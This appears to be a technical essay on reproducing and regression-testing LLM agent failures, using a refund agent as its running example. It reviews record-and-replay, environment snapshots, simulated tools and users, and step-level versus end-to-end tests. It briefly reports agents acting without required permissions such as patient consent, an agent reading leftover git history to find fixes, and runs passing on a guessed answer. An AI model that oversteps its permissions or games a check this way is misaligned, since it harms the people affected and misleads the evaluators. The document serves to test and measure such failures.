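Even a repeatable model can act differently if its tools return something new. In the refund case, the live database already shows the $85 payment, so an agent that looks up the order again may refuse to pay anything. Developers can prevent this by restoring the original data or serving recorded tool results.

The correct response can also change with the date. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days and the developers investigate in week six, the agent should now refuse the return. The developers can give the test a fixed date, but they have to supply it everywhere the agent might look for one, including the prompt, the database and the tools.

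Rate limits, which cap how many requests a program may send in a given period, and outages cause failures that vanish when the service recovers. Suppose the lookup tool had returned the order total but timed out before returning the item prices. The agent might then have used the only amount it had. Once the service was working again, the developers could run the request hundreds of times without seeing the mistake. To reproduce the conditions, they can have a test tool return the same error at the same point, but they need a trajectory that includes failed calls and retries.

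Some agents call several tools at once, and the scaffold may pass the results to the model in the order they arrive. If the return policy arrives before the order details in one run and after them in another, the model receives a different prompt. Developers can remove this difference by having the scaffold wait for all the results and put them in a fixed sequence. The problem is harder when parallel steps change the same data, because the order in which they run can then affect the outcome.

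An agent may also keep notes between conversations. If an earlier session left a note that this customer was returning her whole order, that could explain the $85 refund, and a test with an empty memory would never reproduce it. If the memory carries over between trials, an agent that has noted the correct amount once may get it right every time afterwards. Developers should save the memory as it was before the incident and restore it before each trial.

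### Three meanings of "reproduce"

A developer who calls a failure reproducible may mean that the exact run can happen again, with the same messages, tool calls and results. An exact repeat helps the developer find out what went wrong. Shah reports that a model running locally, with one request at a time and a fixed seed, replays exactly. With a hosted model, developers usually need a recording. Shah's tool measures how often the model chooses the recorded action again.

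The developer may instead mean that the same failure can happen again, whatever route the agent takes. For the refund test, this means another run that pays back the order total instead of the price of the scarf. A test needs this kind of reproduction to show that it has captured the problem. If the failure occurs with probability p in each independent run, the number of runs n needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

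n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For the refund agent, with p at 15%, that is 19 runs. A failure that affects 1% of runs would need 299.

Reproducing the frequency of a failure means finding that it occurs about as often as before under the same conditions. Developers need this to judge whether a fix has worked, and it takes more data. Three failures in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 36%, so it would not be surprising to see one failure or five in another 20 runs.

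A recording of the bad run will show an $85 refund every time, but it can't show how many customers would receive one. The agent can also fail just as often but in a different way. After a prompt edit, it might still get 3 refunds in 20 wrong, but now by refunding the jacket instead of the scarf.

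## Recording a failed run and replaying it

The shop's developers can't reproduce the $85 refund on demand, but they can save a run in which it happened and reuse the saved results in tests. Programmers have long debugged ordinary software this way. *Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains that most of a program's execution is deterministic, so a recorder only has to log what could differ next time, such as outside inputs or the timing of parallel tasks. To replay the run, the developer executes the program again and feeds it the logged values at the same points. Most of an agent's scaffold is also ordinary deterministic code, and the values that vary come mainly from the model and the tools.

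### How recording and replay work

Chawla and Koul's tool, Chronicle, records runs at their boundaries. A boundary is a point where a run can diverge, such as a model call, a tool call or a routing decision (the choice of which step comes next). The developer marks each boundary with one line of code. Each time the agent crosses one, Chronicle saves the input, the output, and details such as the model version and sampling settings. It removes secrets before saving, because a recording would otherwise contain whatever customers had typed.

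For one of the bad refunds, the record would look like this:

| Crossing | Input | Saved output |
|---|---|---|
| Model, 1st | Customer's message | A call to the lookup tool |
| Lookup tool, 1st | Order number | Jacket $60, scarf $25, total $85 |
| Model, 2nd | Message and order details | A call to the refund tool for $85 |
| Refund tool, 1st | $85 | Refund completed |
| Model, 3rd | Everything so far | Message to the customer |

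Chronicle identifies each crossing by its boundary's name and its occurrence, such as the second model call. Replay means running the agent again while serving saved results at some or all boundaries. It works as follows:

1. The developer starts the agent's code with the original request.
2. When the code reaches a boundary, the replay tool looks up the saved crossing with the same name and occurrence.
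3. If the new call matches the saved one, the tool returns the saved output without calling the model or the real tool.
4. If it doesn't match, replay stops with an error.

Systems differ in what they treat as a match. Chronicle counts crossings, so it stops if the agent looks up the order twice and the record contains only one lookup. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that counting misses a change in the sequence of calls if the number of each call stays the same.

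*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SymTrace, which is built for systems of several cooperating agents and matches requests more strictly. SymTrace compares the position and content of each request with the next saved one, and stops at the first difference instead of searching ahead for a better match. Its recordings also contain the task, the starting state, the configuration and the order of events.

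This kind of replay doesn't need a deterministic model, because the model's outputs come from the record. But Luan and colleagues require the task, code and configuration to stay the same, and the agent's own code to behave identically when it receives identical results. The recorder also has to capture everything that affects the run. If a developer forgets to mark a call to the system clock, Chronicle runs that call live during replay and doesn't detect that the result has changed.

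### Three ways to replay a run

In a full replay, every boundary returns its saved output, so the run makes no model calls. This is useful for testing the code between the boundaries, such as the part of the scaffold that parses the model's tool calls. It can't test a new prompt, because no model reads it. It also leaves the payment records unchanged, so a test has to check the arguments of the tool call instead of checking the records for a refund.

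A developer can also replay only a prefix, the part of the trajectory before a chosen step, and let the agent continue live from there. In the refund case, the developer could reuse the recorded first model call and order lookup, then run the second model call 20 times with the old prompt and 20 times with the new one. Every trial would start from the same order details. But the model would make the refund decision again in each trial, so the old prompt would still lead to a wrong refund only about 15% of the time.

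Chawla and Koul's cut-point replay lets the developer choose which boundaries run live with new code, while the rest return saved results. In this example, the developer would use the saved results of the first two model calls, including the request to refund $85, so the test doesn't depend on the model making the same mistake again. The developer would then run a new version of the refund tool, which should reject the request if it compares the amount with the price of the returned items.

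This works only if the new code accepts the saved call. Suppose the developers change the refund tool to take an item number and calculate the amount itself. The saved call contains an amount and no item number, so they can't run it with the new tool. They would have to replay the prefix and let the model write a new call.

### A trade order in Chronicle

Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six small incidents they wrote themselves. In one, a user asks an agent to make a trade worth about $1,000. The agent confuses the dollar amount with the number of shares, and the order tool sells 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The record has three crossings: a model call, a call to the order tool and a final model call.

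The fix limits the value of an order. The cut-point test replays the first model call from the record, runs the order tool and the final model call live, and checks that the tool blocked the order. Chawla and Koul ran this test on the old code, on the fixed code, and on a version with harmless wording changes that kept the limit. For comparison, they ran the same check while replaying every boundary.

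| Version of the code | Cut-point test | Test that replays everything |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Fails | Fails |
| Fixed | Passes | Fails |
| Harmless edit | Passes | Fails |

The second test always fails because the order tool never runs. The replay returns the recorded sale whether or not the code has a limit.

A pass on the cut-point test means the tool blocks this order. The recorded request is still wrong, and the user still doesn't have the $1,000 trade, so the developers also need a live test to find out whether the agent can do the job.

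The other incidents include a refund based on the order number, an invoice in the wrong currency and the deletion of a production file. Cut-point tests gave the right verdicts on all six incidents and accepted all 30 harmless rewordings. Running the whole set took 3.6 milliseconds. Full replay produced identical results 20 times in a row.

These results show that the mechanism works, but not how many real faults it would catch. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, fixes and checks together. Each incident has only three steps, with no loops or retries. Fixed stand-ins replaced the language models, so it is unsurprising that the 20 repetitions were identical.

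They also tried mutation testing, which makes small changes to code to check whether the tests catch them. They made 192 mutants of the fixed tools. The cut-point tests detected 51, and the tests that replayed everything detected none.

No test built from these six recordings could have detected 110 of the 141 survivors. Some changed code that the recorded input never reaches, and others changed the safeguard without changing its decision on that input. For example, if a mutant raised a refund limit from $25 to $26, the tool would still block an $85 refund. The other 31 survivors changed details that the tests deliberately ignored, such as a status label. None of the survivors let the recorded unsafe action through, but a team that wants to test the exact limit needs more inputs than one incident provides.

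The test that replays everything is also a weak baseline. Chawla and Koul don't compare Chronicle with an ordinary unit test, in which a developer could call the order tool with 1,000 shares and check that it rejects the order. Cut-point replay saves the developer from writing the inputs by hand. It also runs the steps after the tool call, which would matter more in longer incidents than these.

Chronicle can't record tool calls that run in parallel. It also can't yet reproduce an error at a boundary it serves from the record, so it couldn't replay a run in which the lookup tool timed out. Any tool that runs live during a test can do real damage, so developers should run it against a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system.

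### Reproducing 536 failures with SymTrace

Luan and colleagues tested replay with a real model and many more failures. They ran 200 web tasks from two benchmarks once on each of three multi-agent frameworks (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One), using DeepSeek-V4-Flash at temperature zero. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed.

To build the SymFail dataset, three people independently studied each failed run and marked the earliest step where a correctable error led to the failure. A fourth reviewed their work and made the final decision. The three chose the same step in 74% of cases, so there was usually an obvious place to intervene.

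The researchers then tried to reproduce each failure three times by rerunning the task from the start, and three times by replaying the run up to the marked step and continuing live. A language model judged whether the same failure had happened again.

| | Rerun from the start | Replay, then continue live |
|---|---|---|
| Same failure, share of all attempts | 67.97% | 80.78% |
| Same failure in all three attempts | 41.42% | 52.43% |

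The replayed steps matched the originals exactly in all 1,608 attempts, but the marked step and everything after it could still vary. In one case, Wikipedia's servers answered normally in the original run but returned a rate-limit error during the replay. Some of the shortfall may also come from the judge. The researchers checked 72 judgments by hand and found five clear errors, all reproductions that the judge had missed.

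Replay raised the reproduction rate more when the prefix was longer. The gain was about 10 percentage points for prefixes of two or three steps, which made up 71% of cases, and about 26 points for prefixes of nine or more steps.

Reruns reproduced so many failures partly because these systems, unlike the refund agent, failed almost 90% of the time.

### Repairing them

The same study compared six ways of repairing the failures. Three restarted the task and allowed up to three attempts each. One of these simply reran the task, one showed the system its failed answer and asked it to reflect, and one added a critic's instructions. The other three methods replayed the run up to a chosen step, added an instruction and continued live, with only one attempt each.

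The most successful method checked at each step whether the agent had broken a requirement of the task, repeated an action without progress, carried on after an unresolved error, or acted in a way that didn't fit the plan or the results. Fixed rules flagged possible problems, and a language model confirmed or rejected them without seeing the correct answer. At the first step with a high enough score, SymTrace stopped the run, replayed it to that point and told the agent what had gone wrong. Two comparison methods picked a random step or the last step and gave a general instruction to check the work.

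| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Replay to a suspicious step, with evidence | 1 | 20.15% |
| Plain rerun | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Rerun with self-reflection | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Rerun with a critic's instructions | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay to a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay to the last step | 1 | 1.31% |

The targeted method did best on all three frameworks, though it still left four out of five failures unrepaired. Luan and colleagues changed both the choice of step and the instruction, so they can't tell how much each contributed.

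The reruns may also have been too weak a comparison, because their prompts asked for only the final answer and a short note on what evidence would be needed. This could have discouraged the agents from looking anything up. The study reports about 1,000 API calls for plain reruns, but the repair rates imply more than 1,500 attempts. Unless that count is incomplete, many of the reruns did very little work. The threefold advantage over rerunning is therefore less certain than the advantage over picking a random step.

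### Why a successful rerun does not show a repair

A rerun samples every model decision again, so a mistake can disappear even if nobody fixed its cause. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. The refund agent has a pass@3 of 99.7% without any changes, so any repair method that gets three attempts would look almost perfect on it.

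The grader can also accept an answer when the original problem remains. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The first run failed because the web pages it had extracted didn't contain the weather records. With self-reflection or a critic's instructions, the system replied that it couldn't determine the answer. In a plain rerun, the system still didn't find the records and said it had relied on general historical patterns, but the grader accepted its answer of 30%.

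A fairer test compares the repair with doing nothing from the same point. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restore a failed run to a chosen step, replace the agent's action with a proposed correction and let the agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action, which serves as a placebo:

repair effect = success rate with the correction − success rate with the original action

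If the agent succeeds in four out of five runs with the correction and one out of five without it, the correction's effect is the difference, 60 percentage points. Canale and Soulis also discard failures from which the agent often recovers by itself. They kept 62 of the 78 failures that had recurred in repeated attempts. In those 62, the agent recovered after its original action only 3.5% of the time on average.

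Luan and colleagues had no such placebo at the suspicious steps, so some of their 20.15% could be luck. The 3.73% for random steps suggests that luck accounts for a fairly small share, unless agents recover more easily from the steps the method tends to choose.

The shop's developers can test a new prompt the same way, by continuing from the same order lookup with both the old prompt and the new one. If the new prompt gives 20 correct refunds out of 20, they should compare that with about 17 out of 20 for the old prompt, not with the one failed run in the record. They also have to choose the starting point carefully. Shah points out that redrawing an early step redraws every later one too, so a change to an irrelevant step can appear to rescue the run.

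### State that the record leaves out

A recording contains what passed through the boundaries, but the agent's actions also change the systems behind them. Luan and colleagues warn that returning a saved "success" message for a write doesn't recreate the object. If the shop's developers replay the refund from the record and then let the agent check the payment records live, it will find no refund. They have to restore those records too, or run the refund tool for real in a test copy of the system.

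Saved copies of the environment can also be incomplete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state five times with the same random seed. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

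The saved state didn't include the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers, so all five copies continued from the same wrong place. Saving that position removed the differences between the copies and the original. A developer who compared the copies only with one another would have missed the problem. The problem didn't change the final grade in any of the tests, but they used a fixed script instead of a language model, and a model might have reacted differently to a failed tool call.

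The number of runs that count as reproducible also depends on what developers compare. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps. With the settings they had reconstructed, 42 replays matched the original runs in printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random number generator before each step, 68 matched. Most of the difference came from printed login tokens, whose expiry times the software chooses at random. When they ignored printed output, 66 matched without the reset and 70 matched with it.

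Ignoring such differences is reasonable if the developer wants only the final result of a finished run. It is riskier if the agent will continue live, because even replays that match completely can behave differently afterward. In one case, two replays of the same run had passed every check. Liu and Lu then ran a short program that logged out and tried to use an earlier login token to add to a playlist. This worked in the replay that had created a different token for each of its 20 logins. It failed in the replay that had produced the same token every time, because logging out had cancelled that token.

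### When the agent asks for something new

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose testing new models and prompts by "mock replay", which uses the recorded tool results of a past incident. A team could test an upgrade on 50 incidents this way without touching its live systems. They describe a planned evaluation but report no results.

Replay fails when the new version of the agent makes a call that the old one didn't. If the shop's new prompt tells the agent to read the returns policy before paying, the replay tool has no saved result for that call. If the tool served the next saved result instead, the agent would get the result of a different call.

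*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how soon this happens after a change of model. The experiment used two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 14 billion parameters, on software issues from SWE-bench Verified. Gonuguntla picked points 30% and 70% of the way through each run, rebuilt the files by rerunning the earlier commands, and continued with either the same model or the other one. The rebuilding was reliable, with 99.99% of 11,702 commands returning the same status code as before.

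After a switch to a different model at the earlier point, the first new command differed from the recorded one in 74% to 77% of runs, compared with 6% to 35% when the same model continued. Only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps came before the first difference, so the rest of the recording was of little use. Switching at the later point left 34% to 39% of the remaining steps usable.

Gonuguntla compared the exact text of commands, so two ways of reading the same file counted as different. This exaggerates the change in behaviour, although a strict replay system would also stop at such a difference. The models were small and compressed and solved at most 3% of the issues, so the percentages could be quite different for current agents. Still, any model that approaches a task differently from the recorded one will soon need results that the recording doesn't contain.

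Gonuguntla also tried to predict the result of each switch from a recording of the second model doing the whole task alone. The predictions missed all three switches that led to success and included two successes that didn't happen. Five cases are too few for a reliable error rate, but they show that a model's success on its own run may not carry over to a run that another model started.

### Replay for resuming or repeating work

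Temporal, a platform for long-running programs, uses similar recordings to recover from crashes. Its *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* describes a program that crashes partway through an order. Temporal runs the program's code again from the start but returns saved results for the steps that had finished, so the customer isn't charged twice. After it reaches the point of the crash, it runs the remaining steps normally. Developers put model calls and tool calls in separate units called activities, whose results Temporal saves.

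Temporal also offers a replay test, which checks whether changed code can still follow an old recording, not whether a bug is fixed. According to Temporal's *Develop code that durably executes*, adding, removing or reordering activities makes the old recording incompatible, but editing the code inside an activity doesn't. If the shop added a policy check as a new activity before each refund, the replay test would fail on old runs even if the change fixed the bug. The test would still pass if a developer broke the calculation inside the refund activity, because replay uses the saved result. Chawla and Koul adapted Temporal's approach so that the chosen activity could run with its new code.

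Feng and colleagues propose replaying successful runs to make agents cheaper and more reliable. Their system, AgentRR, records a person or a capable model doing a task and summarises the run as an "experience" that a smaller model can follow. A detailed experience might list exact clicks, which are fast to replay but fail if the screen layout changes. A more general one describes the plan and leaves the model to work out the actions. Separate checks block unsafe steps, such as paying without the user's confirmation. *Good to Go* (2026) describes a more rigid version for tasks that recur on a schedule. This version turns one recorded run into a template, fills in the current values and repeats the tool calls without a model.

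Feng and colleagues say they don't aim to reproduce a past run exactly, because the next task will usually differ a little. For the shop, AgentRR would start from one of the 17 correct refunds and try to apply it to other orders. A regression test needs one of the 3 wrong refunds, with the details that caused the mistake unchanged.

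## Rebuilding the environment the agent acted in

A recording of the $85 refund has no result for a call that the original agent never made. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on recorded results from 121 tool servers and returns an error for any call that wasn't recorded. An agent therefore fails if it takes an unrecorded route, even a good one. This setup gives every model identical conditions, which suits a benchmark. It works less well for a regression test, because developers usually want a fix to change what the agent does.

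To test the new version fairly, the developers need something that can answer requests the old version never made. They can restore the original systems, build stand-ins, serve archived pages, query live services or have a language model invent the results. These options are listed roughly from most to least faithful to the situation in which the agent failed.

### Snapshots and containers

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state at a given moment, such as the contents of a database. A container packages a program with the files and software it needs, so that it starts the same way every time. The shop's developers could restore the order database from just before the bad refund, run the refund software in a container, and let the agent call any tool in any order. The shop's own code would compute a real response to each call, even one the developers hadn't expected.

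Copies of large systems take up a lot of space. WebArena, a benchmark that runs whole websites in containers, needs 89 GB for its copy of Wikipedia, according to *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026). A snapshot of a live database also contains customers' personal details, which the team has to remove without removing whatever triggered the failure. The team can also easily leave something out. Kamiński and colleagues found that some otherwise valid tasks failed because a database table or file was missing when the agent ran.

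A snapshot goes out of date when the product changes. Ishmam and Marino built six versions of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each styled after a different period of web design, and kept the tasks and data the same. Open-source agents that worked from screenshots were vulnerable to the design changes. Agents that read the page as text became brittle after training on a single version. Passing a test on last year's copy of a website is therefore weak evidence that an agent will work on the current one, and developers have to update the copy when the real site changes.

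### Seeded databases and stand-in services

The shop can't take a snapshot of its bank's system. For systems like that, developers can write a stand-in, a small program that accepts the same calls and returns similar responses. They can connect it to a seeded database, which holds only the records they put there. τ-bench works this way. The refund test would need one customer, one order with a jacket and a scarf, and a payment service that records refunds without moving money.

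Unlike a recording, a stand-in can respond to calls in a new sequence and keep track of their effects. If the agent refunds $25 and looks up the order again, it will see the refund. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) notes that such environments avoid the cost and delay of calling real services, but usually take a lot of manual work to build.

Error messages are easy to get wrong when simulating a tool. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared coded stand-ins with the real personal applications they imitated, after giving both the same data. Stand-ins based only on the documentation returned generic errors. Those whose builders had also studied how the real tools behaved reproduced specific error codes and formats, and scored about three times as high on two measures of text similarity. Inaccurate error messages could affect a test's result, since many agent failures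 begin with a tool error that the agent doesn't recover from.

A stand-in becomes outdated when the real service changes and nobody updates the copy. Developers can check for this by periodically sending the same harmless requests to both and comparing the responses.

### Archived web pages

For an agent that browses the public web, developers can save the pages it visited, including their images and scripts. The saved copy usually doesn't include the server that produced the pages, so the agent can reread a product page but can't get results for a new search term or a different filter. *WebForge* (2026) explains that Mind2Web, a benchmark with 2,350 tasks on 137 websites, uses saved pages and grades the agent's predicted actions one step at a time.

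Archives are cheap to keep, but old ones can give misleading results. *LiveWeb-IE* (2026) tested systems that extract facts from web pages, using pages saved in the early 2010s and their live versions in November 2025. The comparison included only pages on which the correct fact had stayed the same, yet the accuracy scores of systems that used GPT-4o to read the page's code fell by an average of 15% on the live versions. The test covered 100 pages and a gap of more than a decade, so it is a poor guide to how quickly a recent archive loses its value.

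### Read-only access to live services

Developers can also let the agent query real services while blocking anything that would change them. They don't have to build a copy, and every new query gets a real answer. But the answers reflect the state of the services on the day of the test. In the shop's case, the $85 refund has already gone through by then.

Kamiński and colleagues measured how often live results change by repeating the tool calls from 246 recorded trajectories. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% reproduced the recorded effect exactly and 0.4% had clearly broken. The other 67% worked but returned something different, which is hard to notice because the call still succeeds. A further 320 calls failed for unclear reasons, so the share of broken calls could be as high as 26%. Developer tools gave the same result 90% of the time, compared with 19% to 25% for searches of scholarly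 and government sources.

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of changes in the web from those of changes in the agent. The researchers saved an agent's output for 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a backpacking bag for under $75, and graded it against the live pages it cited. The average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. The output was the same each time, and repeated grading of another fixed set varied by less than a percentage point, so changes to the pages probably caused most of the drop. The researchers also ran three agents afresh 30 days apart, graded each run promptly, and found no systematic decline. Developers who test on live sites should therefore grade a run soon after it finishes, and check its claims against current pages instead of an old answer.

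Expected answers also go out of date. In *WebFovea* (2026), 13 of 100 live-site tasks had a reference answer that was outdated or used a different definition, and 16 sites were unreachable from the researchers' network. *Back to Basics* (2026) removed 107 of the 643 tasks in WebVoyager, another live-web benchmark, because they were outdated or no agent could complete them from the researchers' network. The same agent scored 60.3% on the full set and 69.2% on the reduced one. Removing tasks alone raised the score, so a team that prunes its suite has to rerun or rescore the old version of its agent on the remaining tasks before comparing it with a new version. Location, time of day and temporary server changes can also distort a comparison (*Emergence WebVoyager*, 2026).

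Using only questions whose answers never change avoids drift, but *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) argues that this excludes every task that needs current information. *PersonaTrail* (2026) instead checks for expired tasks by repeating recorded clicks on the live site, without calling a model. It keeps a task if at least three attempts reach the recorded final page. If fewer than three do, a capable model that is given the answer checks whether the task is still possible. When a product has disappeared, the routine substitutes another that fits the same preference. In a regression test, the substitute would also have to preserve whatever triggered the original failure.

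### A language model that imitates the tools

A language model can produce a plausible result for almost any tool call, so developers don't have to write a stand-in for each tool. But its results may not stay consistent from one call to the next. *EnvSimBench* (2026) cites research in which models predicted a program's behavior less accurately as the number of connected changes increased. After several refunds on one order, a model might report the wrong amount left to refund.

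*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method OpenAI uses to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. The method keeps a real conversation up to a user's message and has a new model write what follows. For a coding agent, the continuation can involve hundreds of tool calls, and reconstructing every outside system may be impractical. An unreleased model making those calls on live systems could also leak information or do damage during the test. When the researchers tested the method on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they therefore had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools.

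They used about 120,000 trajectories from employees' work with Codex, sampled from those for which they had the full state of the code. GPT-5.4 had been the agent in the original runs, and GPT-5.5 took over in the simulated ones. The model imitating the tools could use four aids:

| Aid | Use |
|---|---|
| The original trajectory | Repeat the recorded result for an identical call, estimate one for a similar call, and reproduce temporary failures |
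| The codebase at the right commit (saved version), with any untracked files | Run commands that need no network or outside state, and return the real output |
| A database of past tool calls and results | See what a particular tool's responses usually look like |
| Read-only access to network services | Find out what a network call would probably have returned |

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge the shared start of a conversation and two continuations in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The aids seemed to help individually and to have benefits that added up.

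The judge was also GPT-5.4. It could usually tell real runs from simulated ones when the simulator had no aids, identifying the real run 88% of the time. But a judge and a simulator built on the same model may share blind spots, and the researchers had tuned the prompts for both over eight rounds. A human engineer or a different model might notice flaws that GPT-5.4 missed. The real and simulated runs also differed in both the agent and the source of the tool results, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

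Even a perfect score on this test would show only that the results looked real, because the judge could not confirm that a tool would have returned them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a second check, in which GPT-5.4 was both the original agent and the agent in the simulation. Its rates of misaligned behaviour in simulation were "just about" within the error bars of its real rates. This supports using the simulator to estimate how common a behaviour is over many runs, but a regression test needs the right result in one particular situation.

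Williams and colleagues add that the original trajectory helps less when the new model takes a very different path, which is also when a recording lacks the responses the test needs. Some of the realism came from running real commands in a real codebase, so the 49.5% doesn't measure imitation alone. The shop could reasonably let a model invent delivery updates, but it should use real code for refunds. An imitated refund tool might accept an $85 refund that the real one would reject, and the test would then fail a version that the developers had fixed. The imitation can also change without warning if the provider updates the model behind it.

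### Isolating trials and containing damage

Whichever environment the developers choose, each trial needs its own fresh copy. Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data and exhausted memory can make several trials fail for the same reason. Those trials then provide less information than their number suggests. If the results of any two trials have a correlation of ρ, then n trials estimate the pass rate only as precisely as this many independent ones:

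n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 20 trials and a correlation of 0.2, that is about four.

Shared state can also make an agent look better than it is, as when Claude read the git history (the log of saved changes) left by earlier trials. A test based on a fixed bug has a similar problem if the saved codebase includes later commits, because the agent may find the developers' fix there. Developers should remove that history before each trial, along with any leftover files and caches.

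Trials on live websites are harder to separate. *Back to Basics* found that sites checked for automated visitors more often as requests from one address increased, so one trial could make the next more likely to fail. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of live-web tasks, the researchers ran at most one trial per site at a time and waited two minutes between trials. With that delay, 20 trials on one site would include 38 minutes of waiting.

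An agent under test may also do something destructive, especially if the test comes from an incident in which it already did. Kamiński and colleagues require any server that can change data to run in a sandbox. Their tasks can list forbidden effects, such as changing the wrong record, and an agent that causes one fails outright. Read-only access still carries some risk, because an agent can send private data to an outside service in a search query. Allowing only approved addresses and giving the agent made-up customer details is safer.

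### Simulated users

A fixed opening message is enough for the refund test until the agent asks which item the customer wants to return and needs a reply. Developers often use a second language model to play the customer, with a private script that describes the customer's goal and what she knows.

The choice of model for the simulated user can change the agent's score considerably. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 customer-service tasks, with seven different models simulating the user. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, though each combination ran only once per task, so chance may account for some of the spread. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated user had broken its instructions.

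The most common violation was giving information before the agent asked for it. One simulated customer opened with his name and phone number, although the task required the agent to request them. Such disclosures barely changed the success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. A grader that checks only the outcome would therefore miss the problem. In the refund test, a customer who mentioned that the scarf cost $25 would give the agent the number it had failed to work out. The script should tell the simulated customer what to hold back, and a separate check should flag trials in which the customer reveals it too early.

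Simulated users are also more cooperative than real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 models in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. People sent short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and were polite about a third as often. In a small trial, prompting for a more lifelike persona brought some habits closer to those of people but lowered the overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The participants were also playing a role, so real customers may behave differently from them.

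Simulated users represent some groups worse than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated users with people on 18 retail tasks, using GPT-4o as the agent. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and human success rates was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty using only five simulated runs each, so luck in those runs probably added to both gaps. That luck wouldn't explain the difference between the groups, because both groups did tasks from the same set.

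When developers compare two versions of an agent, they should use the same model and script to simulate the customer. The model may not stay available for long, however. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the original τ-bench study had, but it had been unavailable since October 2025. A team that has to switch models can run the old agent with both simulated customers to see how much the switch alone changes the score. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

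## Testing the whole run or a single step

An end-to-end test runs the whole agent from the customer's message until it stops, then checks the outcome. A step-level test holds a prefix of a recorded run fixed, asks the model for one decision and checks that decision. For the $85 refund, the two tests could look like this:

| | End-to-end test | Step-level test |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The order before any refund, and the customer's message | The same message, the recorded order lookup and its result |
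| What runs | The whole agent, in a test copy of the shop | One model call |
| Pass | The payment records show exactly one refund for this order, of $25 | The model calls the refund tool with $25 |
| Fail | Anything else | The model calls the refund tool with another amount |

The step-level test also has to allow for decisions that are neither right nor wrong yet, such as reading the returns policy or asking the customer to confirm the item before issuing the refund. The developers can let those trials continue until the agent first calls the refund tool, then check the amount.

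### What a step-level test gains and loses

Testing one decision takes a single model call. This saves little in the refund run, which has only three model calls, but the failed back-office runs that Canale and Soulis studied averaged 66 steps. When the test fails, developers also know which decision to look at, whereas a failed whole run could have gone wrong at any step.

But a single-step test depends on how the agent works now. If the developers change the refund tool to take an item number, the model's call no longer contains an amount and the single-step test breaks. The end-to-end test still works because it reads the payment records. Changing the model can also make single-step tests unreliable. Zapier found that its single-step tests marked down stronger models for taking other valid routes.

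Anthropic likewise advises against requiring a particular sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. Checking the outcome is safer but can still be too narrow, as in the flight-booking task where the check rejected a valid solution from Claude Opus 4.5.

A step-level test can also pass when the agent would never have reached that step. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) simulates 47 real cases in which an advocate helps a patient get care, for example by finding out which insurer will pay for a walker and ordering it. Two models passed 29.8% and 44.0% of their runs unaided, but 91.5% and 97.2% when the researchers gave them a verified route. The models could carry out the steps but often couldn't work out which ones to take. A fixed prefix gives away part of the route, so a suite of only step-level tests could miss such failures.

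### Right outcome, wrong route

An outcome check can pass a run that reached the right result unsafely or by luck. For example, an agent that always refunds the order total will pay the correct amount when a customer returns everything in her order.

BABA-Bench estimates how often agents take an unacceptable route. Its software checks each action as the agent takes it, and no language model decides the grade. The agent must have permission, must have confirmed the facts it relies on, and must not do anything the case prohibits. Across 14 models, agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs, but they broke at least one rule in 254 of those 921 (28%). The most common fault, in 164 runs, was acting without a necessary permission, such as a patient's consent.

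Outcome checks alone could mislead a team choosing a model. Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%. When Vasudevan and colleagues also required the agents to follow the rules, both scored 52.5%.

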